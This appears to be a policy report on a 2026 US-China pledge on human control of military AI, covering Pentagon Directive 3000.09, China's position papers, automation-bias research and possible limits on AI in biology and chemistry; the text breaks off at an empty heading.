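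On 20 November, back at the White House, Trump announced the "joint guardrails". Explaining why they were needed, he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would slow American innovation and help China. His position may be more consistent than it sounds, because he appears to reject rules made by international bodies but accept those he negotiates himself with Xi. In the remarks quoted in these reports, he did not connect the guardrails with armed forces, so they might concern commercial models, military systems or both.

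The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times made the announcement sound less definite. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports Trump as saying that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards. He actually said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do" them.

Bessent announced the military pledge in a CNBC interview the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The interviewer asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China while also trying to win the AI race. Bessent replied that America had to stay ahead, but that competition had nothing to do with an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human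 being involved".

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, interpreted Trump's remarks similarly. He told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

### How far to trust Bessent's account

Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents said. Bloomberg reported that he was at Trump's side as the meeting opened, and he had helped create the AI dialogue. The White House's rapid-response account on X posted a clip of the interview that day, so the administration was willing to publicise his claim.

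He also had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because he was presenting it as one of the major achievements of a trip that, in KJZZ's judgment, had produced few tangible results. The Epoch Times, the American newspaper that first published Frudd's report, asked the White House for more information but had received no answer by publication.

By late November Beijing did not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Both governments' versions would be consistent if Xi made his general point that AI should remain under human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the exchange in military terms, as may have happened. Beijing would then have no reason to contradict Bessent, since Xi's principle covers all AI, including military AI. It would also have no reason to adopt his wording, which is more specific than anything Xi is on record as saying.

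It is also possible that the presidents discussed military operations and that China preferred not to publish this. The public evidence cannot settle the question. There is much stronger evidence that Xi and Trump spoke about human control than that they agreed on a rule for armed forces.

### The pledge, word by word

Even if Bessent reported the agreement accurately, his words leave most of its content open, partly because he gave two versions of it in one interview. The broad version requires human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the narrow one requires it before anyone launches a "major military operation".

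He was speaking live on television, so his phrasing can't be expected to be as precise as a legal text. Reading it closely still helps identify the questions that a written agreement would have to settle.

**"Involved"** is the loosest word in both versions. An officer who approves a strike is involved in it, but so is a technician who switched on the software, or a general who receives a report while the missiles are in the air. The term in the Lima pledge, human "control", implies that a person can determine what happens, whereas someone can be involved without that power. Taken literally, "involved" would make the 2026 pledge almost impossible to break, because people build, deploy and activate every weapon. For the pledge to rule anything out, "involved" has to mean at least that a person can stop the attack (on the loop), and perhaps that a person must approve it (in the loop), but Bessent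 did not say which.

**"Any military decisions"** has the opposite problem of covering far too much. Armed forces use software to order spare parts, schedule repairs and plan supply routes. These are military decisions, and nobody is likely to want a bilateral agreement about them. The phrase also covers urgent defensive decisions, such as when to fire at an incoming missile. Some warships carry guns that can do this automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly.

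The rest of the phrase, "that SI makes", is puzzling too. If a person must approve a strike, it is more natural to say that the person makes the decision on the software's recommendation. Bessent's words better fit an arrangement in which the software decides and a person supervises. They also seem to leave out decisions that people make on a machine's advice. For example, a general who orders an air raid after reading a software-compiled target list has made the decision himself, however little he checked the list.

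Some news reports have described the agreement more broadly than Bessent's quoted words do. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, paraphrased the agreement as covering military decisions that "use" AI. That wording would also cover the general and his target list, along with the decision-support systems that may influence commanders most.

**"Major military operation"** limits the narrow version to large or important events but doesn't define which events qualify. A government could judge an operation by the number of troops or weapons, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of starting a war. These measures often give different results. An attack on a head of state might use only one missile, but its likely consequences are enormous. A blockade may involve dozens of ships yet kill nobody.

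"Operation" normally means a set of actions under one plan, so a single strike might not count as one. When Bessent spoke about autonomy, he instead used "major military actions", which could include a single important strike. If the pledge applies only when someone "launches" an operation, a president could order a campaign and then let software choose every target for months.

"Autonomous" is the only word in Bessent's account that describes what the machine does. It clearly covers a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody watching, but it may not cover one that does so while an operator watches and can intervene. If it covers both, major actions require a human in the loop; otherwise, the two countries have accepted that a supervisor with a few seconds to react is enough.

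### A drone strike and a cyber response

The difference between the broad and narrow versions is easiest to see in particular cases.

A commander sends an armed drone to patrol a disputed stretch of sea. Three hours later, its software identifies a small boat as a missile craft and the drone sinks it, without anyone watching or approving the strike.

This breaches the broad version of the pledge, because software made a military decision without human involvement. The commander's government might reply that he was involved because he sent the drone, but by that standard the pledge would permit every autonomous weapon ever deployed and would have little apparent purpose.

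Under the narrow version, the government has probably kept its word, since sinking one small boat is not a major military operation and a person launched the patrol. The narrow version leaves a serious gap, because many critics of autonomous weapons most want to prevent machines from killing people without anyone's approval.

Now suppose the boat belonged to the other country's coastguard and twelve people died. The strike could lead to a war, so a government that defined "major" by consequences would call it a breach even of the narrow version. But the drone's software had no information about who was on the boat, and the commander did not know that the drone would find it. A rule is useful only if commanders can tell in advance when they need a human decision, and they can't if the rule depends on how badly things turn out.

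In the second case, which involves no weapons in the ordinary sense, an air force uses AI to defend the network that connects its radars. The software detects an intruder, blocks it, traces the attack to a server abroad and disables that server, all in two seconds.

The broad version prohibits all of this, including blocking the intruder, because that was a military decision the software made alone. No armed force is likely to accept such a rule, since waiting for an officer to approve each step would give the intruder time to do damage.

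The narrow version allows the software to block the intruder, and probably to disable one server. That changes if the server also ran a port city's power supply and disabling it cut off electricity to a million people. Measured by its effects, that would be a major attack on another country that no person chose to launch. The air force could argue that an officer launched it months earlier by switching the software on, but this is no more convincing than the same argument for an automatic nuclear response.

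The broad version is therefore too strict for cyber defence, and the narrow version is too lax for drones. If the two governments meant either, they more likely meant the narrow one, because Bessent used the word "major" twice and the narrow version would require fewer changes from either armed force. A better rule might list the decisions that a person must make, such as firing at a crewed vessel or attacking a network outside one's own territory, instead of relying on the word "major". Each government would then have to reveal something about what its machines can already do.

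### The state of the talks before Miami

Both governments had promised a session of the dialogue in November, but by the end of the month neither appeared to have announced that one had taken place. It is also unclear who will lead the delegations. Bessent and He Lifeng are the obvious candidates, but a dialogue run by economic officials would need military officers to take part in order to turn Bessent's remarks into a rule for armed forces.

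The presidents will probably next meet in December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Neither government appears to have published plans to discuss AI there, and trade may take up much of the time because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January. Still, the AI dialogue progressed from a spokesman's answer in May to matching written accounts from the two governments in September. If both readouts from Miami included even the narrow version of the military pledge, it would have the same standing as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The two sides could also include the pledge in the action plan they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

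## How each military defines human control

Bessent's promise that a human will be "involved" has little practical effect until armed forces turn it into orders, training and software settings. The United States already has a detailed public rule on autonomous weapons, which does not require a human in the loop. China has published principles and a description of the weapons it would ban, but does not appear to have published a comparable rule for its own forces.

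### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank those targets, time the shot and steer the missile.

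Under this definition, a drone that attacks by itself is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call it off. If Bessent used the word in this sense, his pledge requires a human in the loop, but he probably did not have the Pentagon's definition in mind. Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even participants in the American debate cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

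The directive's central requirement is that designers build weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out. The right level varies by weapon. A gun that protects a ship from missiles has to react faster than a drone looking for vehicles in a city, so a single standard would suit one of them badly. But the Pentagon could still have set a minimum for each type of weapon.

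The word "allow" also matters, because the rule mainly governs how weapons are designed. If a weapon gives its operator a clear display and ten minutes to think, its designers have met the requirement even if the operator approves a strike without looking. Other clauses require the people who use weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but none sets a minimum time for a decision.

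Some of the requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. Its controls must show operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must try it against an adversary working to defeat it.

Most autonomous weapons that attack people, or that attack anything other than in close defence, also have to pass a senior review, in two stages:

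1. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, examine the design. They check that it leaves room for human judgment, limits the attack in time and space, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before the armed forces put the weapon into use, a similar panel examines the results. By then the training and controls must have worked in practice, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.

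The weapon may need both reviews again if engineers later substantially change its algorithms or the armed forces want to use it against different targets.

The exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones are also exempt if they fire at objects rather than people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

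A drone that finds and sinks a small boat without anyone's approval would therefore need both reviews, but the Pentagon could lawfully field it afterwards. Software that traces a cyberattack and disables the server behind it would not need either review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and the revision did not change that.

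It is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. If that was because nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, the review may deter such proposals, or its exemptions may cover most of what the armed forces want. If officials had instead granted waivers, the review may be easy to avoid.

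### The American rewrite of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, but also to ensure that AI is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do both. The memorandum also cancelled Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which had restricted AI in nuclear launch procedures. A classified annex may have replaced some of those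 restrictions.

A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment.

In April, the Pentagon had already approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

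A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may accurately describe current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future. But the promise depends on the meaning of "critical", which is as open to interpretation as Bessent's "major".

The Pentagon and one of its suppliers had already fought publicly over who sets these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies, not a supplier, should decide how it used software. It labelled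 Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company sued.

Anthropic asked for a stricter rule than the government's Directive 3000.09, which permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Those companies can therefore do little to hold the Pentagon to a promise of human control.

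Hegseth wants many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, five days after the White House announced the AI dialogue with China, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants large numbers of cheap drones alongside expensive weapons, and that the military will test them in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that requires the command to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials are to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

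The command does not exist yet. The president can create it himself, but Hegseth may need Congress to give it the budget and purchasing powers he described, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the annual defence bill may not include either version.

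These plans fit awkwardly with Directive 3000.09. Its definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use, so a combat trial seems to require both stages of the review. Hegseth also wants engineers to keep adapting drones as the enemy adapts, while the directive requires a new review after substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms. If engineers update targeting software every week, officials will have to decide each week whether the changes are substantial. The easiest solution would be to weaken the review, and Hegseth could do so in the directive's overdue update.

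In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published some evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its softer guidelines. It had surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But keeping a promise of human control depends on this kind of routine work, and the Pentagon apparently does not plan to hire more people to do it.

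### China's position papers

China described the weapons it would ban in a position paper for UN talks in Geneva in April 2018. A working paper of July 2022 kept the same five features and called weapons that have them "unacceptable":

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it after it starts.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target.
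- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper seems to call a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Almost no commander would want such a weapon, because it could turn on his own troops and he could not switch it off. Like the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, China's proposed ban therefore rules out something nobody appears to be planning.

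A narrow ban could still be worth having. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army depended on them, and agreement would have been harder later. But those weapons were real products that companies were trying to sell.

The 2022 paper also describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but remain under human control. This means that people can suspend them at any time and use them in line with the law of war, which amounts to having a human on the loop.

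The boat-hunting drone shows how differently the two governments use the word "autonomous". The Pentagon would call the drone autonomous and send it for review. Under China's paper it would be acceptable if an officer could recall it by radio, even if he never saw the boat. If the radio failed, the drone would fall into the large gap between the paper's two categories, because it would no longer meet the standard for an acceptable weapon but would not have all five features of an unacceptable one.

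A joint promise not to build "autonomous" weapons would rule out many weapons under the American definition and almost none under the Chinese one. Each government has chosen the definition that restricts it least. The American definition is broad because it triggers a review, while the Chinese definition is narrow because it triggers a ban.

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI is broader. It calls on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and ensure that people can halt them at any time. Like the November 2025 white paper, it does not explain which weapons are relevant. It also warns that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts (quoted in War on the Rocks).

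Beijing's latest statements are broader and less specific. According to War on the Rocks, the Chinese readout of the September 2026 summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and Xi repeated this in Shenzhen. The principle applies to all AI in the country, from chatbots to missiles, but it is too general to help a Chinese officer decide whether to switch a drone to automatic.

### Faster command in the People's Liberation Army

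Chinese military plans put more emphasis on speed. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the armed forces have since made "intelligentisation", their word for building AI into weapons and command, a main aim. In 2022 the Pentagon described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces, such as a communications hub, and attack them with missiles, aircraft and cyber units together. The Pentagon is not a neutral source, but its description fits what Chinese military writers have published.

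Software that picks out weak points is decision support, so a person could approve every attack in such a campaign. But the concept works only if Chinese commanders act before the Americans can move or repair the target, and checking each recommendation uses up some of that time.

The Chinese Communist Party has strong reasons to keep people in charge. It insists on the army's loyalty and doesn't want either machines or generals to act on their own. But central control can also lead to more automation, because leaders in Beijing who don't trust junior officers' judgment may prefer software that carries out their instructions exactly.

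Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak networks and whether AI was trustworthy enough to use in war. The articles are not orders or official policy, but they suggest that Chinese officers have military reasons to want some human control, apart from anything Xi has promised Trump.

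### Declarations, summits and UN votes

The United States and China both endorsed a short "call to action" in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. They have rarely supported the same text since then.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Wrote and led it | Did not endorse |
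| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a list of good practices that the United States drafted and more than 50 countries have endorsed. Under it, these countries should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of the declaration resembles Directive 3000.09, and neither document requires a human in the loop. An early draft included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

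China's refusal to endorse the US text is easy to explain, because it would have committed Beijing to American standards. Its refusal to endorse the Seoul document is harder to explain, because the Netherlands and South Korea were among the hosts and China had signed the text in The Hague. The Seoul document was more specific, which may have put Beijing off.

The American position changed after Trump returned to office. The Biden administration supported the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked for little more than a report. In November 2025, the United States was one of only five countries, including Russia, that opposed a follow-up resolution. At a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

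The two governments have also avoided binding rules in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of experts was drafting elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The process works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. American negotiators have long preferred "human judgment" to "meaningful human control" because they think a commander can exercise judgment without controlling each shot. China says it supports a ban, but a ban based on its five features would prohibit little.

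This record makes a broad treaty unlikely soon. A bilateral pledge is more plausible, because Trump dislikes rules from international bodies and China would not have to sign a text that Washington wrote for other countries.

### Thirty seconds to decide

Arithmetic can show what human control is physically possible. Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, approaching at 1 km per second. The missile will hit in 30 seconds, so an officer who needs 10 seconds to check the target and approve a shot has time to do so.

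If 20 missiles arrived together, she would need 20 × 10 = 200 seconds to check them all. That is almost seven times as long as she has, so she could check only three.

Even this is optimistic, because the ship's own defences need time to work. If the ship has to destroy each missile at least 5 km away to avoid the debris, it has to do so within 25 seconds. An interceptor that also flies at 1 km per second takes 5 seconds to travel that far, so the ship has to fire by the 20th second. If the software takes 3 seconds to recognise the missiles, 17 seconds remain, which is enough for an officer to do one full check. The ship would need 20 officers to check 20 missiles.

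The officer can instead spend her 10 seconds on the whole group. She confirms that the ship is under attack and that no friendly aircraft are in that direction, then lets the software fire at everything approaching at that speed. She has made a real decision about the attack as a whole, but not about each shot.

Directive 3000.09 allows this without a senior review. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of aircraft, and a weapon that attacks only that group counts as semi-autonomous. If the operator instead switches on the automatic mode and watches, the exemption for defending crewed ships applies.

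The danger is that the group may include something that does not belong there. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the identification.

People also make mistakes, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee a better decision, particularly when that person is frightened and has only minutes to act. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

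The time available depends heavily on how far away the missiles are detected. If they were detected at 300 km, the officer would have 300 seconds, more than enough to check all 20. Better sensors can therefore make human control more practical.

An attacker usually faces much less time pressure than a defender. A commander planning a raid on an airfield can choose when it starts, and staff can check each target the night before. A mobile launcher that may drive away in a few minutes is an exception. The Pentagon's new doctrine cites speed to suggest that the military may need fully autonomous systems, but this argument is much stronger for close defence than for planned attacks. If the two governments want to limit "major" operations, they could require a person to approve every target in a planned attack without leaving their ships defenceless.

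### Experiments on automation bias

People who have enough time to evaluate a machine's advice may still trust it too much. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

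Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to a military decision. In two experiments, a total of 558 people played drone operators. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, then saw one picture again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a recommendation, and they could change their decision.

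The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed with them, participants still reversed their decision in roughly two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment and in somewhat fewer in the smaller one. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

The participants were volunteers playing a game with unusually difficult pictures, and nobody died if they were wrong. Trained officers might resist bad advice more often. But the robot had a terrible record, whereas military software will usually be right, which makes it harder for an operator to stay suspicious. In Skitka's experiment, a generally reliable aid made students less attentive.

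Training may help. Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with very little knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore make operators rely too much on the software if it teaches them only enough to feel comfortable with it.

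Suppose a targeting system flags 1,000 vehicles and misidentifies 50 of them. An operator reviews all 1,000 and at first doubts each of the 50 mistakes. If she then defers to the software as often as participants in the larger drone experiment did, she will approve about 33 strikes on the wrong vehicle. Her government could still truthfully report that it had kept the promise Bessent described, because a human was involved in every decision.

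A better rule would require the operator to look at the original pictures before seeing the software's assessment, and would protect her from punishment for refusing a strike. Both are feasible in a planned attack, but the officer with 17 seconds to defend her ship would have no time to look at the pictures.

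## Limits on AI in biology and chemistry: what is agreed and what is proposed

The United States and China have agreed to no new limits on AI in biology and chemistry. By early December 2026, no official of either country appeared to have claimed, even in a remark to the press, that the two had done so. Such limits would concern which weapons people can make, while the pledges on human control concern how armed forces use weapons they already have.

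### The nearest official statements

The September summit in Washington would have been a natural occasion to agree on such a limit. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that both governments urged Iran to keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, so they were willing to discuss weapons of mass destruction. But the report does not mention AI in connection with biological or chemical weapons.

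The Shenzhen summit added little on AI in biology and chemistry. According to Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, Xi called for joint work to "prevent security risks associated with AI". That phrase would cover a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, but also a hacker attacking a power station. Bessent's account of what the presidents agreed at the summit, quoted in The Straits Times, concerns only military decisions and operations.

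Bessent came closest two months earlier. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. On 21 September, the day after he met He Lifeng, he told CNBC which risks he meant, but published accounts of his answer differ. The Reuters text in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as listing uncontrollable agents, "non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors". Reporter, a Greek news site covering the same interview, adds non-state actors involved in biological weapons. Yeni Şafak also reported a reference to biological weapons, so Bessent probably made one and Reuters shortened the quotation. He was listing subjects for later talks, and neither the Reuters nor the Reporter version mentions chemical weapons.

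He does not seem to have pursued the subject in public. In his speech of 10 November, as quoted by The Straits Times, he proposed exchanging methods for testing advanced models. These could include tests of biological knowledge, but he didn't say so. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* listed people using AI to help build bioweapons among the two countries' shared concerns. This was AFP's own description, which neither government had announced.

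Trump has proposed using AI to enforce the existing ban on biological weapons, rather than limiting AI itself. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, quotes his promise to the UN in September 2025 to help enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The closest thing to a common text is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The signatories said they were "especially concerned" about the risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they did not promise any limits.

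### What the conventions already ban

Both countries, however, have long accepted a ban on biological and chemical weapons. They are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which define a prohibited weapon mainly by its purpose rather than by how it was made.

The BWC covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no protective or other peaceful justification. Developing a weapon from a virus designed with AI would therefore be just as illegal as developing one from a virus found in a bat. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep a small sample of either virus. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concluded that this definition by intent can adapt to current and future technology.

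The CWC works similarly. It treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine, farming, industry or protection against attack, and their types and quantities suit those purposes. Chlorine is lawful for treating water but not for filling artillery shells. The treaty also lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection, but its ban extends beyond the lists. If AI designed a new nerve agent, making it for an attack would break the treaty even though the substance was on no list. Using AI to find a new antibiotic or a better battery material remains legal.

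This flexible definition leaves a gap between a design and a weapon. The BWC bans developing agents but does not mention research, and a computer file containing a genetic sequence is not an agent. A government could ask an AI model for a hundred versions of an untreatable plague, store the results, and claim to be studying a threat. Other governments would have good reason to doubt the claim if there were no vaccine programme, but the treaty does not specify when research becomes development.

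Neither convention forbids a model that could help someone make a weapon, as long as its developer has a peaceful purpose. A company that carelessly releases such a model has not produced a biological weapon. A new agreement on AI would add the most by addressing this gap.

The conventions bind states, which must stop people in their territory from making these weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the United States and China both supported in 2004, also requires every state to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring them. So the two countries already have a duty to keep biological weapons from terrorists, whatever their new dialogue produces.

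That duty has become harder to carry out. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, points out that governments wrote the treaties with state programmes in mind, in which staff grew pathogens in secure facilities for battlefield use. Universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now have powerful tools too, including AI that designs proteins and organisms. The paper describes the treaties as mismatched with this technology but not obsolete.

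### Four possible bans

A headline about "a ban on AI in biology and chemistry" could refer to at least four different agreements, which would restrict different people and prevent very different amounts of useful research.

The two governments could promise not to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This would bind their armed forces and state laboratories, which the conventions already forbid from making such weapons by any method. The promise would hardly limit research if it kept the conventions' exemption for defensive work. If it covered all military biology, army scientists could no longer use AI for work such as designing vaccines for soldiers. Like the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, the promise would mostly rule out something that neither government admits to wanting. It would be more useful if it also stated that designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing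 one.

A much more ambitious agreement would forbid anyone to build models with dangerous capabilities. It would bind companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and university groups that train specialised models on genetic or chemical data. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed a similar rule, that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

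This version would do the most damage to research, because the same capability often has both good and bad uses. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape the immune system could help an attacker, but it could also help health officials choose next year's vaccine. Chemistry has the same problem, because a company can hardly build software that avoids poisons without training it on what makes a molecule poisonous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that software built to find medicines had generated about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of them.

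The agreement would also have to define "dangerous". Textbooks and search engines already help people who want to make weapons, so measuring a model's "uplift" is a better test than checking whether it contains harmful information. Researchers use the term for how much an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task above what other tools allow. Someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

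Governments could try to keep non-state actors from using these capabilities, instead of banning the capabilities altogether. This version is closest to Bessent's September remark. It would not restrict the two governments' own laboratories, which makes it easier for both to accept. But "non-state actors" literally includes every university and drug company, so a workable text would have to refer to unauthorised users.

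The companies that run the models would bear most of the burden. They can refuse certain questions, check who their customers are and give approved biologists fuller access. None of this works once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its tendency to refuse. An effective agreement would therefore have to restrict the publication of weights, at least for the most capable models.

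A ban on publishing model weights would affect the two countries unequally. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Beijing could reasonably see the ban as an attempt to weaken its industry. Among scientists, it would mainly hurt students, small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries, who rely on free models and would find it harder to prove that they deserved access.

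Controls on ordering synthetic DNA and chemicals would apply when someone tries to turn a design into a physical substance, and would not restrict AI itself. A biologist can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it back. Before filling an order, many large suppliers voluntarily use software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real researcher.

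The controls would bind suppliers, makers of desktop DNA synthesisers and their customers. If a company received 100,000 orders a year and its software flagged 1,000 of them, spending half an hour checking each flagged order would take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. Researchers would lose some time and privacy, but hardly any would have to abandon a project.

Screening can fail if a buyer finds a careless supplier in a third country or uses a desktop machine. It can also fail if AI redesigns a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that screening software missed many such designs, although it caught most of them after its developers updated it. Chemical suppliers have a similar problem, because a new poison will not be on their lists, though some of its ingredients may be.

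The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think-tank, urged governments to strengthen controls on biological weapons without "strangling the dynamism of the biotechnology revolution". Order screening comes closest to meeting that standard, and it also works against attackers who never used AI. A ban on dangerous capabilities might prevent more harm if everyone obeyed it, but it would impose a much greater burden and depend on a definition that nobody has settled.

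### Rules in each country

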